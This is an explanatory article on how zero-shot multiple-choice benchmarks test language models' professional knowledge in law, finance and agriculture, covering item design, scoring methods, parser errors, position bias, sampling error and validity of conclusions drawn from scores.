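# Zero-shot tests of language models on professional knowledge in law, finance and agriculture: what they measure and where they fail

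## Zero-shot tests of professional knowledge: the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. The models' training text includes statutes, finance textbooks and farming manuals, so they can often answer exam questions written for future lawyers, investment analysts or agronomists. Researchers measure this ability by giving a model such questions, frequently from real professional exams, and counting the correct answers. In a zero-shot test, the model gets the question and some instructions but no solved examples.

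*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. In its example, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. In a legal benchmark, the ability might be knowledge of contract law, the task a set of bar examination questions, and the metric the share answered correctly. Construct validity is how well the task and metric represent the ability.

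Benchmarks often reuse examination questions. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38.2% drew on human examinations or other existing sources, and 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their questions. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Multiple choice is popular partly because it is cheap: a program can mark thousands of answers by comparing letters. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot serve every purpose.

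The usual metric is accuracy, the proportion of questions that the model answers correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Anyone who cites a score on 100 bond questions as a sign of what a model knows about bonds is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

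### The parts of a multiple-choice question

Test developers use "item" to mean a single question together with its options and answer key. The three invented items below cover contract law, finance and agriculture.

> On Monday the owner of a field offers in writing to sell it to a neighbour, who already rents a second field from him. He promises to keep the offer open until Friday. She gives nothing in return for that promise. On Wednesday he tells her that he has sold the field to someone else. On Thursday she writes to accept the offer. Under the traditional common law rule, does she have a contract to buy the field?
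>
> A. Yes, because the owner promised to keep the offer open until Friday.
>
> B. Yes, because an owner can withdraw a written offer only in writing.
>
> C. No, because the owner withdrew the offer before she accepted it.
>
> D. No, because an offer to sell land lapses after two days.

> A bond has a face value of $1,000, pays a coupon of 5% once a year and matures in exactly one year. It costs $980 today. What is its yield to maturity?
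>
> A. 5.00%   B. 5.10%   C. 7.00%   D. 7.14%

> A grower wants to apply 92 kg of nitrogen per hectare, using urea that is 46% nitrogen. How much urea does each hectare need?
>
> A. 42 kg   B. 92 kg   C. 170 kg   D. 200 kg

The stem is everything before the options. The answer key is the option scored as correct, which is C in the contract question and D in the bond and fertiliser questions. The other options are distractors. In its *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), the American College of Veterinary Internal Medicine (ACVIM) tells its question writers that a candidate with the required knowledge should be able to answer correctly and a candidate without it should not.

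Much of that depends on the distractors. In the bond item, each distractor results from a specific mistake. The buyer pays $980 and receives $1,050 a year later, so the yield is 1,050/980 − 1, or 7.14%. A candidate who picks 5.00% has repeated the coupon rate. Dividing the $50 coupon by the price gives 5.10%, and dividing the total gain of $70 by the face value instead of the price gives 7.00%. If the distractors had been 0.3%, 45% and 900%, someone who had never heard of yield to maturity could have found the key by elimination.

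The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), a manual from the US National Board of Medical Examiners, includes a check on the stem. A knowledgeable candidate should usually be able to answer with the options covered. The bond and fertiliser items pass easily. Distractors need not be wholly false, however. In an item that asks for the most likely diagnosis, several diagnoses may be possible, as long as experts agree on which is most likely.

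### One item as three prompts

A prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. The zero-shot prompt for the fertiliser item contains an instruction and the item.

> Choose the correct option.
>
> A grower wants to apply 92 kg of nitrogen per hectare, using urea that is 46% nitrogen. How much urea does each hectare need? A. 42 kg  B. 92 kg  C. 170 kg  D. 200 kg
>
> Answer:

A few-shot prompt places some solved examples before the same item.

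> Choose the correct option.
>
> A grower wants to apply 60 kg of potash per hectare, using a fertiliser that is 60% potash. How much fertiliser does each hectare need? A. 36 kg  B. 60 kg  C. 100 kg  D. 150 kg
>
> Answer: C
>
> A grower wants to apply 51 kg of nitrogen per hectare, using a fertiliser that is 34% nitrogen. How much fertiliser does each hectare need? A. 150 kg  B. 77 kg  C. 51 kg  D. 17 kg
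>
> Answer: A
>
> A grower wants to apply 92 kg of nitrogen per hectare, using urea that is 46% nitrogen. How much urea does each hectare need? A. 42 kg  B. 92 kg  C. 170 kg  D. 200 kg
>
> Answer:

Zero-shot chain of thought drops the examples again and asks for reasoning.

> Choose the correct option.
>
> A grower wants to apply 92 kg of nitrogen per hectare, using urea that is 46% nitrogen. How much urea does each hectare need? A. 42 kg  B. 92 kg  C. 170 kg  D. 200 kg
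>
> Answer: Let's think step by step.

The model now writes out its working before answering D, for instance that each kilogram of urea contains 0.46 kg of nitrogen and that 92 divided by 0.46 is 200. With the first two prompts, an evaluator can either compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options or let it write a reply and extract the letter.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, gave the terms zero-shot and few-shot their present use. Until then, researchers had usually adapted a model to each new task by training it further on thousands of solved examples, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the instruction and any examples in the prompt. Their few-shot prompts typically held between 10 and 100 examples,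 and their zero-shot prompts held only an instruction in ordinary language. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces their illustration, in which the model has to translate "cheese" into French with no examples, one example or several.

Among other things, solved examples can show a model what form its answer should take. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot. Brown and colleagues attributed the gain to the examples showing that the answer had to be exactly one word. They called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what form of answer an instruction calls for. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because they list the possible answers.

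Chain-of-thought prompting began in the few-shot setting, where Wei and colleagues (2022) wrote step-by-step reasoning into the solved examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could draw out similar reasoning without any examples. After the model had written its reasoning, a second prompt repeated the whole text and added a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the two prompts raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7%. The same model reached only 33.8% with eight solved examples that left out the reasoning, and 93.0% with eight that included it. But on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with the zero-shot method.

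Those scores are now dated, and solved examples have lost some of their advantage. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested recent strong models, such as the Qwen2.5 series, on mathematics problems and found that examples with reasoning no longer improved on zero-shot chain of thought. The models tended to ignore the examples and follow the instructions. Many newer models also write out their reasoning without being asked. Two scores labelled "zero-shot" may therefore come from different procedures, one with a long chain of reasoning before each answer and one with none.

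The label "zero-shot" describes the prompt, not the training text, so the model may have already seen the material in training. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, zero-shot and without access to any documents, which it could only have done by drawing on facts from its training. Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms leave open whether a model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises patterns it saw in training. They also reported that a bug in their filtering had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text. A model that answers the urea item zero-shot was almost certainly trained on text about the composition of urea, probably on similar exercises, and possibly on the same item with its key.

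### Recall, application and judgement

Items also differ in what a candidate who has the knowledge must do with it. The dispute over the field can be the basis for a question of each kind.

A recall question would be "Under the traditional common law rule, what must someone give in return for a promise to keep an offer open to make that promise binding?" The answer is something of value, which lawyers call consideration, and a candidate can learn it from a textbook. The item above tests application. The candidate has to notice that the neighbour gave nothing for the promise, conclude that the owner was free to withdraw the offer, and check that he did so before she accepted. The fact that she rents another field from him is irrelevant.

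It matters a great deal to a third question, which is how her lawyer should advise her now. She would have little basis for a threat to sue, and making one might sour relations with her landlord. She could ask him for a binding first refusal on the field she rents, approach the new owner, or let the matter rest. Competent lawyers might well disagree, and good advice would depend on what else she told them. This kind of professional judgement is hard to test with an item that has one key. Billings and colleagues require that experts agree on the best option, so a writer who follows their rules must leave out questions on which good practitioners differ, or add facts until only one answer remains.

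Professional examinations test more than recall. According to an article in The Bar Examiner, a journal for the officials who run bar admissions in the United States, the multiple-choice questions on the bar examination test legal principles and the ability to apply them to facts. Billings and colleagues also prefer application items for examinations with serious consequences. But whether an item tests recall or application depends partly on what the candidate has seen before. Billings and colleagues count recognising a previously encountered situation as recall, so the field dispute is a recall item for a student who has already worked through it in a practice book. The same is true for a model that was trained on the item, and an evaluator often cannot know whether it was.

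### Correcting a score for guessing

A candidate who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option items right by guessing. Chance-corrected accuracy adjusts for this. If p is the proportion of correct answers and c is the proportion expected from guessing, the corrected score is (p − c)/(1 − c).

The formula assumes that the candidate knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected proportion correct is then p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula. Guessing alone scores 0, a perfect paper scores 1, and a result worse than guessing is negative. With three options, 60% correct becomes (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.40, and with four it becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.47.

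| Options per item | Score from guessing (c) | Corrected score for 60% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Correcting for guessing can change how a result looks. Kojima and colleagues also tested their prompt on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra questions, where it raised accuracy from 22.4% to 33.5%. The corrected scores are 0.03 and 0.17, so without the prompt the model did barely better than guessing.

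*STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark for microeconomics, uses an equivalent rule. It gives one point for each right answer and deducts 1/(n − 1) for each wrong one, where n is the number of options. A model that gets 60 of 100 four-option items right and 40 wrong scores 60 − 40/3, or about 47 points. If the number of options varies within a test, the correction must be calculated separately for each item, as in *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual arts.

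*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets c at the accuracy of the best constant answer. This matters for yes-or-no questions when one answer is correct more often than the other. If "yes" is correct in 70% of cases, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70% without reading the questions. A score of 75% is corrected to 0.50 if c is 0.50, but to only 0.17 if c is 0.70. The formula also assumes blind guessing. A candidate who can rule out one obviously wrong option in every four-option item guesses right a third of the time, and the standard correction then gives too much credit.

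### Licences and certifications

Many of the items come from licensing examinations. In *Testing Basics*, Kane and Mroch (2017), writing as staff of the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, say these examinations are meant to protect the public from people who are not ready for entry-level practice. They check for a minimum of knowledge, skills and abilities. Kane and Mroch acknowledge that a bar examination cannot realistically cover everything a new lawyer needs, and that passing does not guarantee competence in all situations. Most US jurisdictions therefore combine multiple-choice questions with essays and performance tests.

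The two finance examinations used most often to test language models lead to voluntary certifications. Private organisations grant such designations and the law does not require them, according to a June 2025 investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and two other bodies. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter covers investment analysis and portfolio management. CFA Institute's *Overview of the CFA Program* (2025) lists three levels of examination, the last of which includes written answers as well as multiple choice. The Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certification covers the measurement and management of financial risk. *FRM Program and Exams*, from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), describes two papers made up entirely of multiple-choice questions. Both organisations also require relevant work experience before they award the credential.

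## How a model's answer becomes a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-likelihood scoring uses only these probabilities, while generative scoring uses a reply that the model writes. Both approaches have variants, and a model can get an item right under one variant and wrong under another, as with this invented finance item.

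> What does a bond's modified duration measure?
>
> A. Time to maturity
>
> B. Sensitivity of price to interest rates
>
> C. Annual coupon income
>
> D. Risk of default

The answer key lists B as correct. The word "duration" makes option A an easy mistake. For simplicity, suppose C and D never come close to being chosen.

### From probabilities to an answer

The simplest method compares only the probabilities of the option letters. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-shot version in which the prompt contains the question and the lettered options and ends with "The correct answer is:". The evaluator looks up each letter's probability as the next token, ignores all other tokens, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. If the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.40, and B is the most probable letter, the item is marked right if B is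 the correct option.

Comparing the probabilities of the option letters always yields one of the options, even when the model would have written something else. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, gives an example from biology. The correct letter was the most probable of the four, but the most probable token overall was "Zygote". The model's answer is scored as correct if the evaluator compares only the letters, but as wrong if the model has to write its answer.

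The evaluator can also ask how probable the full text of each option is after the question. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. These products are tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead. For an option with tokens y₁ to yₖ after a prompt x, the score is

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

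The closer the sum is to zero, the more probable the text. In some versions, including the one in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), the prompt contains only the question, so the model's input never includes all the options at once. This works for the duration item but not for a question that begins "Which of the following".

Suppose each word in the duration item is one token, and the log-probabilities sum to −6.0 over option A's 3 tokens and −9.0 over option B's 6. A has the higher sum, so if the raw sum is used, A counts as the model's answer and the item is marked wrong. But B is twice as long, and each additional token can only lower the sum. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2.0 for A and −1.5 for B, so if the average is used, the model's answer is B, which is correct.

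The average per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models could therefore assign the same probability to every text and still get different averages. EleutherAI is a non-profit laboratory whose program, the LM Evaluation Harness, runs many published tests. The Harness reports the raw sum as "acc" and the sum divided by the number of bytes, which in English is roughly the number of characters, as "acc_norm". Option A has 16 characters and option B has 38, so the results are −0.375 and −0.237, and B again scores higher. Another variant subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, which favours the option whose probability the question raises most.

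Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long options. His alternative, Bayesian accuracy, calculates the probability of each option from an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. It showed less length bias than either the raw sum or the average.

Suppose a prompt used for generative scoring tells the model to end with "Final answer:" and a letter. The model instead writes, "Modified duration estimates how much a bond's price changes when its yield changes. The correct option is therefore B." The answer is right, but the parser, the program that extracts answers, searches for "Final answer:", finds nothing and marks the reply wrong.

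| Scoring method | Option A | Option B | Answer recorded | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.30 | 0.40 | B | Right |
| Log-probability of the full text | −6.0 | −9.0 | A | Wrong |
| The same, per token | −2.0 | −1.5 | B | Right |
| The same, per byte | −0.375 | −0.237 | B | Right |
| Generated reply, strict parser | | | None | Wrong |

### When the parser fails

A parser's errors can be much larger for some models than for others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 openly available models zero-shot on six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked them to end each reply with "Final answer: X". Both a pattern-matching parser and a large language model that read the whole reply marked the answers. The language model agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 replies. The parser put the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points too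 low, which dropped it almost 18 places in the ranking. The parser's error for Gemma-3 27B was 0.1 points, and that model rose almost five places.

Only 0.5 of the 23.8 points came from replies in which the parser could not find an answer. The rest came from replies in which the text it found did not match the key. For example, a parser that accepts only "B" will reject "B, sensitivity of price to interest rates".

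Frontier models also lose marks to parsing errors. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics problems, better parsing of the same replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that failed answer extraction was the most common type of error on GSM8K for Phi-4-Reasoning, a model trained to reason at length, with each of three prompts.

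A parser can make an effect appear where there is none. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a trial run on whether a wrong hint misleads models. The parser marked 154 of 400 replies correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. But every reply marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the parser treated as part of the answer. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 replies were correct.

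Many evaluators now use a second language model to extract the answer. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) instructs its extractor not to solve the question, and to report when a reply contains no clear answer or several conflicting ones. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried fixed patterns first and then a language model, and obtained an answer from 99.9% of replies. They also checked 1,280 results by hand, concentrating on those marked wrong, and agreed with 98.7% of them.

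The evaluator must still decide how to treat unreadable replies. A model that answers 60 of 100 items correctly and gives 10 unreadable replies has an accuracy of 60% if those replies count as wrong and 67% if the evaluator leaves them out. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning, counts unreadable replies as wrong and publishes which ones they were. *QVAC Genesis III* reports the share of valid answers separately.

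### Why different methods do not belong in one ranking

Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options immediately after the prompt. A reasoning model would normally write out its working before answering, perhaps several thousand tokens of it, but this method skips that step. On an item that asks for a bond's yield, the model would have to rank the options before writing any of the calculation.

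Some models let users switch off the reasoning phase, which gives an idea of how much it affects scores. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, did this with two models on 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests reasoning and reading rather than knowledge of law. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, which means it made almost four times as many mistakes, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. Both models could still write a reply, so the test was less restrictive than log-likelihood scoring.

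Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the methods on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects that include professional law and professional accounting. The 36 models they tested averaged 39.9% with log-likelihood scoring and 62.0% when they could reason before giving a final answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, the averages were 21.1% and 44.3%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood scoring limits the models' ability to solve problems.

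Lack of room to reason explains only part of the difference. Models told to write only the final answer still averaged 59.4% on MMLU and 38.0% on MMLU-Pro, so most of the gain came from letting them write their answers at all. This may be because developers train such models to reply to users, which makes the bare text of an option an unlikely continuation even when it is correct.

The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why LLaMA 65B, then a leading open model, scored much lower on the company's public leaderboard than in the paper that introduced the model. LLaMA scored 63.7% on MMLU when it had to write the letter of its answer, 63.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the letters, and 48.8% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answer options. Falcon 40B scored 57.1%, 55.8% and 52.7% under the same three methods,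 so it ranked above LLaMA only under the third.

According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, log-likelihood scoring is standard for models that have had only initial training on text, because they often cannot answer in a clean format. For models further trained as assistants, generative scoring has been the norm since about 2024. Some benchmarks still combine the two. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks the options by length-adjusted log-probability for open models but uses written replies for closed models, whose probabilities are not available. BhashaBench, which covers law, finance and agriculture in India, also mixes scoring methods. If a closed model beats an open one that was scored differently, readers cannot tell how much of the lead is due to the scoring.

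### Option order, labels and wording

A model's score often changes when the correct answer is moved to another position, though it should not. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, with zero-shot prompts and any built-in reasoning mode switched off.

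| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Solved examples sometimes widened the gap. With five examples and direct answers, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B grew to 56.9 points, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed. Language also affected the gap. On the Chinese version, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with chain of thought, while DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.2. Li and colleagues describe models with a built-in reasoning mode as "nearly immune", but they tested that mode on only two models, both from DeepSeek.

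The position of an answer option matters most when a model has little other information. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the options of 400 legal items without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. Earlier research summarised in *Bits or permutations?* (2026) had identified the labels A to D as a main cause of such preferences, but on the legal items, position mattered more than the label. *Bits or permutations?* also cites a 2026 study by Tamba of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%, because above that range the models made too few errors to reveal it.

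In Ku's study, shuffling the answer options of 1,037 LSAT questions changed GPT-5's score from 98.8% to 98.7%. The score of DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, a much smaller model, also changed little, from 56.7% to 57.5%, even though 150 of its answers went from right to wrong and 158 went from wrong to right.

Changing the order probably didn't cause most of those changes. When Ku asked the small model each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 35.3% of the questions. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of order by measuring how often answers change when the order changes, then subtracting how often they change when the same prompt is repeated. If 30% of answers change after shuffling and 27% after repetition, the order accounts for 3 percentage points.

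Prompt wording can lower a model's score if it prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Ku tried a plain question, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an expert LSAT instructor, and an instruction to reply with the letter only. On the 1,037 questions, none of the eight models' overall scores changed significantly, and GPT-5 stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%. All eight are reasoning models, which work through a question before they reply, even when the reply may contain only a letter. In the experiment by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the models could not reason first when the prompt demanded the bare answer, and their average score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 73.6% to 43.1%.

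Wording can also affect whether a model chooses an option at all. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from mathematics questions and allowed models to abstain. On questions it had answered correctly in every run of the original test, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31.2% of cases when the prompt mentioned only the penalty for a wrong choice. It did so in 9.1% of cases when the prompt told it to abstain if no option was valid. An ordinary accuracy score cannot reveal this weakness, because every question in the test has a correct option.

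### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with a fixed prompt and a reliable parser, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that proportion is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 70% on an 88-question test has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/88) = 0.049, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 60% to 80%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula treats the questions as independent. If several share one case description, a model that misreads the case may get them all wrong, and the true standard error is larger.

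Results from a short test can be misleading, as Ku's study shows. On a 77-question LSAT, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. The difference was statistically significant, and an evaluator with no other data might have concluded that the letter-only prompt was much better. On the 1,037 questions, the same prompts gave 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. At these accuracies, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for the 77-question test and 1.5 for the 1,037 questions.

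When two models or settings face the same questions, they are better compared question by question than by their percentages. When Ku switched off GPT-5's reasoning on the 77-question paper, four right answers became wrong and no wrong answers became right. The score fell by 5.2 points, but a four-to-nothing split can easily occur by chance (p = 0.125). The effect was clear only on the larger set of questions.

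The formula fails for perfect scores because it gives an error of zero. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, the result that gave Ku's paper its title. But a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all 77 correctly about once in ten attempts. Kimi scored 97.2% on the larger set and 97.4% in a later run on the same 77 questions.

A second run may also give a different score because models usually choose each token partly at random. Repeated runs show how much a model's score on these particular questions varies, while more questions reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on others of the same kind. An evaluator needs both. Running an 88-question paper five times produces 440 answers, but they reveal less about how the model would do on other questions than answers to 440 different questions would.

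Results also vary with how the evaluator accesses the model. Wang and colleagues sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' chat websites and through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which researchers normally use, and ran every question five times. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the APIs on average. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the APIs and 94.8% through the websites. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, their ranking through the websites was almost unrelated to their ranking through the APIs (a correlation of 0.11).

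Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, which is one reason to report how a score was produced. Readers need to know the model version, the date, the route of access, the full prompt, the reasoning setting, the scoring method, the treatment of unreadable replies, the number of runs and how the evaluator combined them. The reasoning setting matters because scores, such as those on the CFA examinations, can differ between direct answers and chain of thought. The method of combining runs can also change the score. In Ku's repeated runs on the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 97.3% when only its first answer counted and 99.0% when the most common of five answers did.

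## What would make a score evidence of professional competence

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions on contract law correctly, and a law firm concludes that it can rely on the model to review contracts. The firm is making several claims, and Michael Kane, a former research director of the National Conference of Bar Examiners, developed a method for separating them. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. The last leads from the score to a decision. Applying these inferences to the law firm's case gives an argument with four premises.

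The argument from a test score to a firm's reliance on a model has four premises. The scoring premise is that the model answered 90 of 100 test questions correctly. The generalisation premise is that a model that does so would also answer about 90% of other questions of this kind correctly. The extrapolation premise is that a model with that accuracy reviews real contracts to an acceptable standard. The decision premise is that the firm is justified in relying on a model that meets that standard. Together, these premises imply that the firm is justified in relying on the model.

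If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. But each makes a different claim and needs its own evidence.

The scoring premise requires a correct answer key and a reliable way of reading the replies. *Validation of educational assessments* mentions checks on the wording of questions, the response options and the training of human raters. When testing a model, the evaluator also has to compare the parser's results with a human reading of the replies.

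A score generalises to the rest of the field only if the questions are a fair sample of it and there are enough of them. Even if the questions are a random sample, a score of 90 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. The evaluator also needs evidence that the score stays about the same when the option order and wording change, and that the model did not see the questions in training. The best protection against such exposure is to use questions written after the model's training ended.

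Extrapolating from a test score to professional work needs a comparison with the work itself. For instance, experienced lawyers could grade the model's reviews of real contracts without knowing who or what wrote them. Reviewing a contract includes tasks that a short question leaves out, such as finding the relevant clause in 80 pages or noticing that one is missing. Errors also accumulate. If a review takes ten steps and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

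The decision premise depends on how much harm errors would do and who would catch them. A model that overlooks an unlimited liability clause in one contract out of 50 may be useful if a lawyer reads every contract afterwards, and dangerous if nobody does. Sherbino's list of questions to ask at each of Kane's steps includes whether the standard can be defended. A score of 90% does not show whether the other 10% were harmless mistakes or the kind that lead to lawsuits.

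### Content, criterion and construct validity

Psychologists have traditionally distinguished three kinds of validity. A hypothetical test can show how they differ. It has 100 multiple-choice questions and is meant to measure whether a model knows enough about fertilisers to advise growers.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions cover the whole field they stand for. Fertiliser advice, for example, includes calculating doses, interpreting soil tests, timing applications and protecting nearby water. If 80 of a test's 100 questions are dose calculations, the test has low content validity, however well written the questions are. Experts check content validity by first defining the field and then comparing the questions with it.

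Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with an independent measure of what the test is supposed to indicate. For a test of agricultural knowledge, agronomists could grade the advice that ten models give to real growers. If the models with higher test scores also give better advice, the test has criterion validity. Psychologists call this validity concurrent if both measurements are taken at about the same time, and predictive if the test comes first.

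Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The concept comes from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues explain in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) that it matters whenever an attribute can't be measured directly, the way temperature can with a thermometer. Differences in scores on the fertiliser test should come from differences in knowledge of fertilisers, but they might instead come from skill at arithmetic, or at picking out the right option from its wording, which some models can do without seeing the question.

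Test scores are stronger evidence of professional competence when they agree with other tests of the same ability, such as written questions about fertilisers (convergent validity). They should agree less with tests of unrelated abilities, such as a film quiz (discriminant validity).

A test can have criterion validity without measuring what its name suggests. If larger models are better at almost everything, a model's score on a fertiliser test would predict the quality of its farming advice, but its score on a film quiz might too. The fertiliser test would still be a useful predictor, but there would be little evidence that it predicted well because it measured knowledge of fertilisers.

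According to Alaa and colleagues, Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that content and criterion validity are forms of evidence for construct validity, and Cronbach came to agree. On this view, researchers validate an interpretation of the scores rather than the test itself. A score of 90% might be good evidence that a model knows textbook agronomy but poor evidence that it can advise a grower whose field floods every spring.

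### What supports a person's examination result

Licensing bodies rarely watch candidates do real work, although this would be the most direct way to judge them. Kane explains in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner, that performance varies a great deal from task to task, so examiners would have to observe many tasks. The National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside examination with real patients. When two observers rated the same student in different situations, their ratings agreed no better than chance.

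Licensing bodies therefore test particular competencies that new practitioners need, such as applying legal principles to facts. Kane calls these competencies "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice. Knowing contract law does not make someone a good negotiator, but a lawyer who doesn't know it puts clients at risk. A low score is thus fairly strong evidence that a candidate is not ready, while a high score is much weaker evidence that the candidate is ready. The law firm wants to make this weaker inference about its model.

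For human candidates, the examination is only part of the evidence of competence. Law schools assess students over several years and can set projects that take months. Most licensing bodies also check a candidate's character. CFA Institute and GARP require work experience, and doctors go through supervised training. However, Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) calls law the only profession or trade in the United States that requires no training or apprenticeship of this kind before practice.

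People's skills also tend to go together. Someone who has learned enough law to pass the bar examination has usually also learned to read a long file, follow instructions and ask about a missing fact, so examiners can leave much of this untested. According to Kane's article in The Bar Examiner, licensing tests tend to leave out routine tasks such as scheduling and record keeping. It is risky to assume that a model has such abilities, because it may explain the rules on filing deadlines correctly and still enter the wrong date in a calendar.

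A third source of support is practice analysis, in which new practitioners report what work they do and experts use the results to decide what to test. This support applies only partly to models. If a practice analysis shows that new lawyers often deal with contract disputes, questions on contracts are relevant to that work no matter who answers them. But the analysis identifies what a person needs to learn, and a model may fail at something no human candidate would.

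A model has no record of supervised professional training, and nobody can assume that its skills go together as a person's do. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to think that professional examinations serve the same purpose for models as for people. A model may well have the skills that an examination doesn't test, but its score is not evidence of them.

### Do bar examination scores predict good lawyering?

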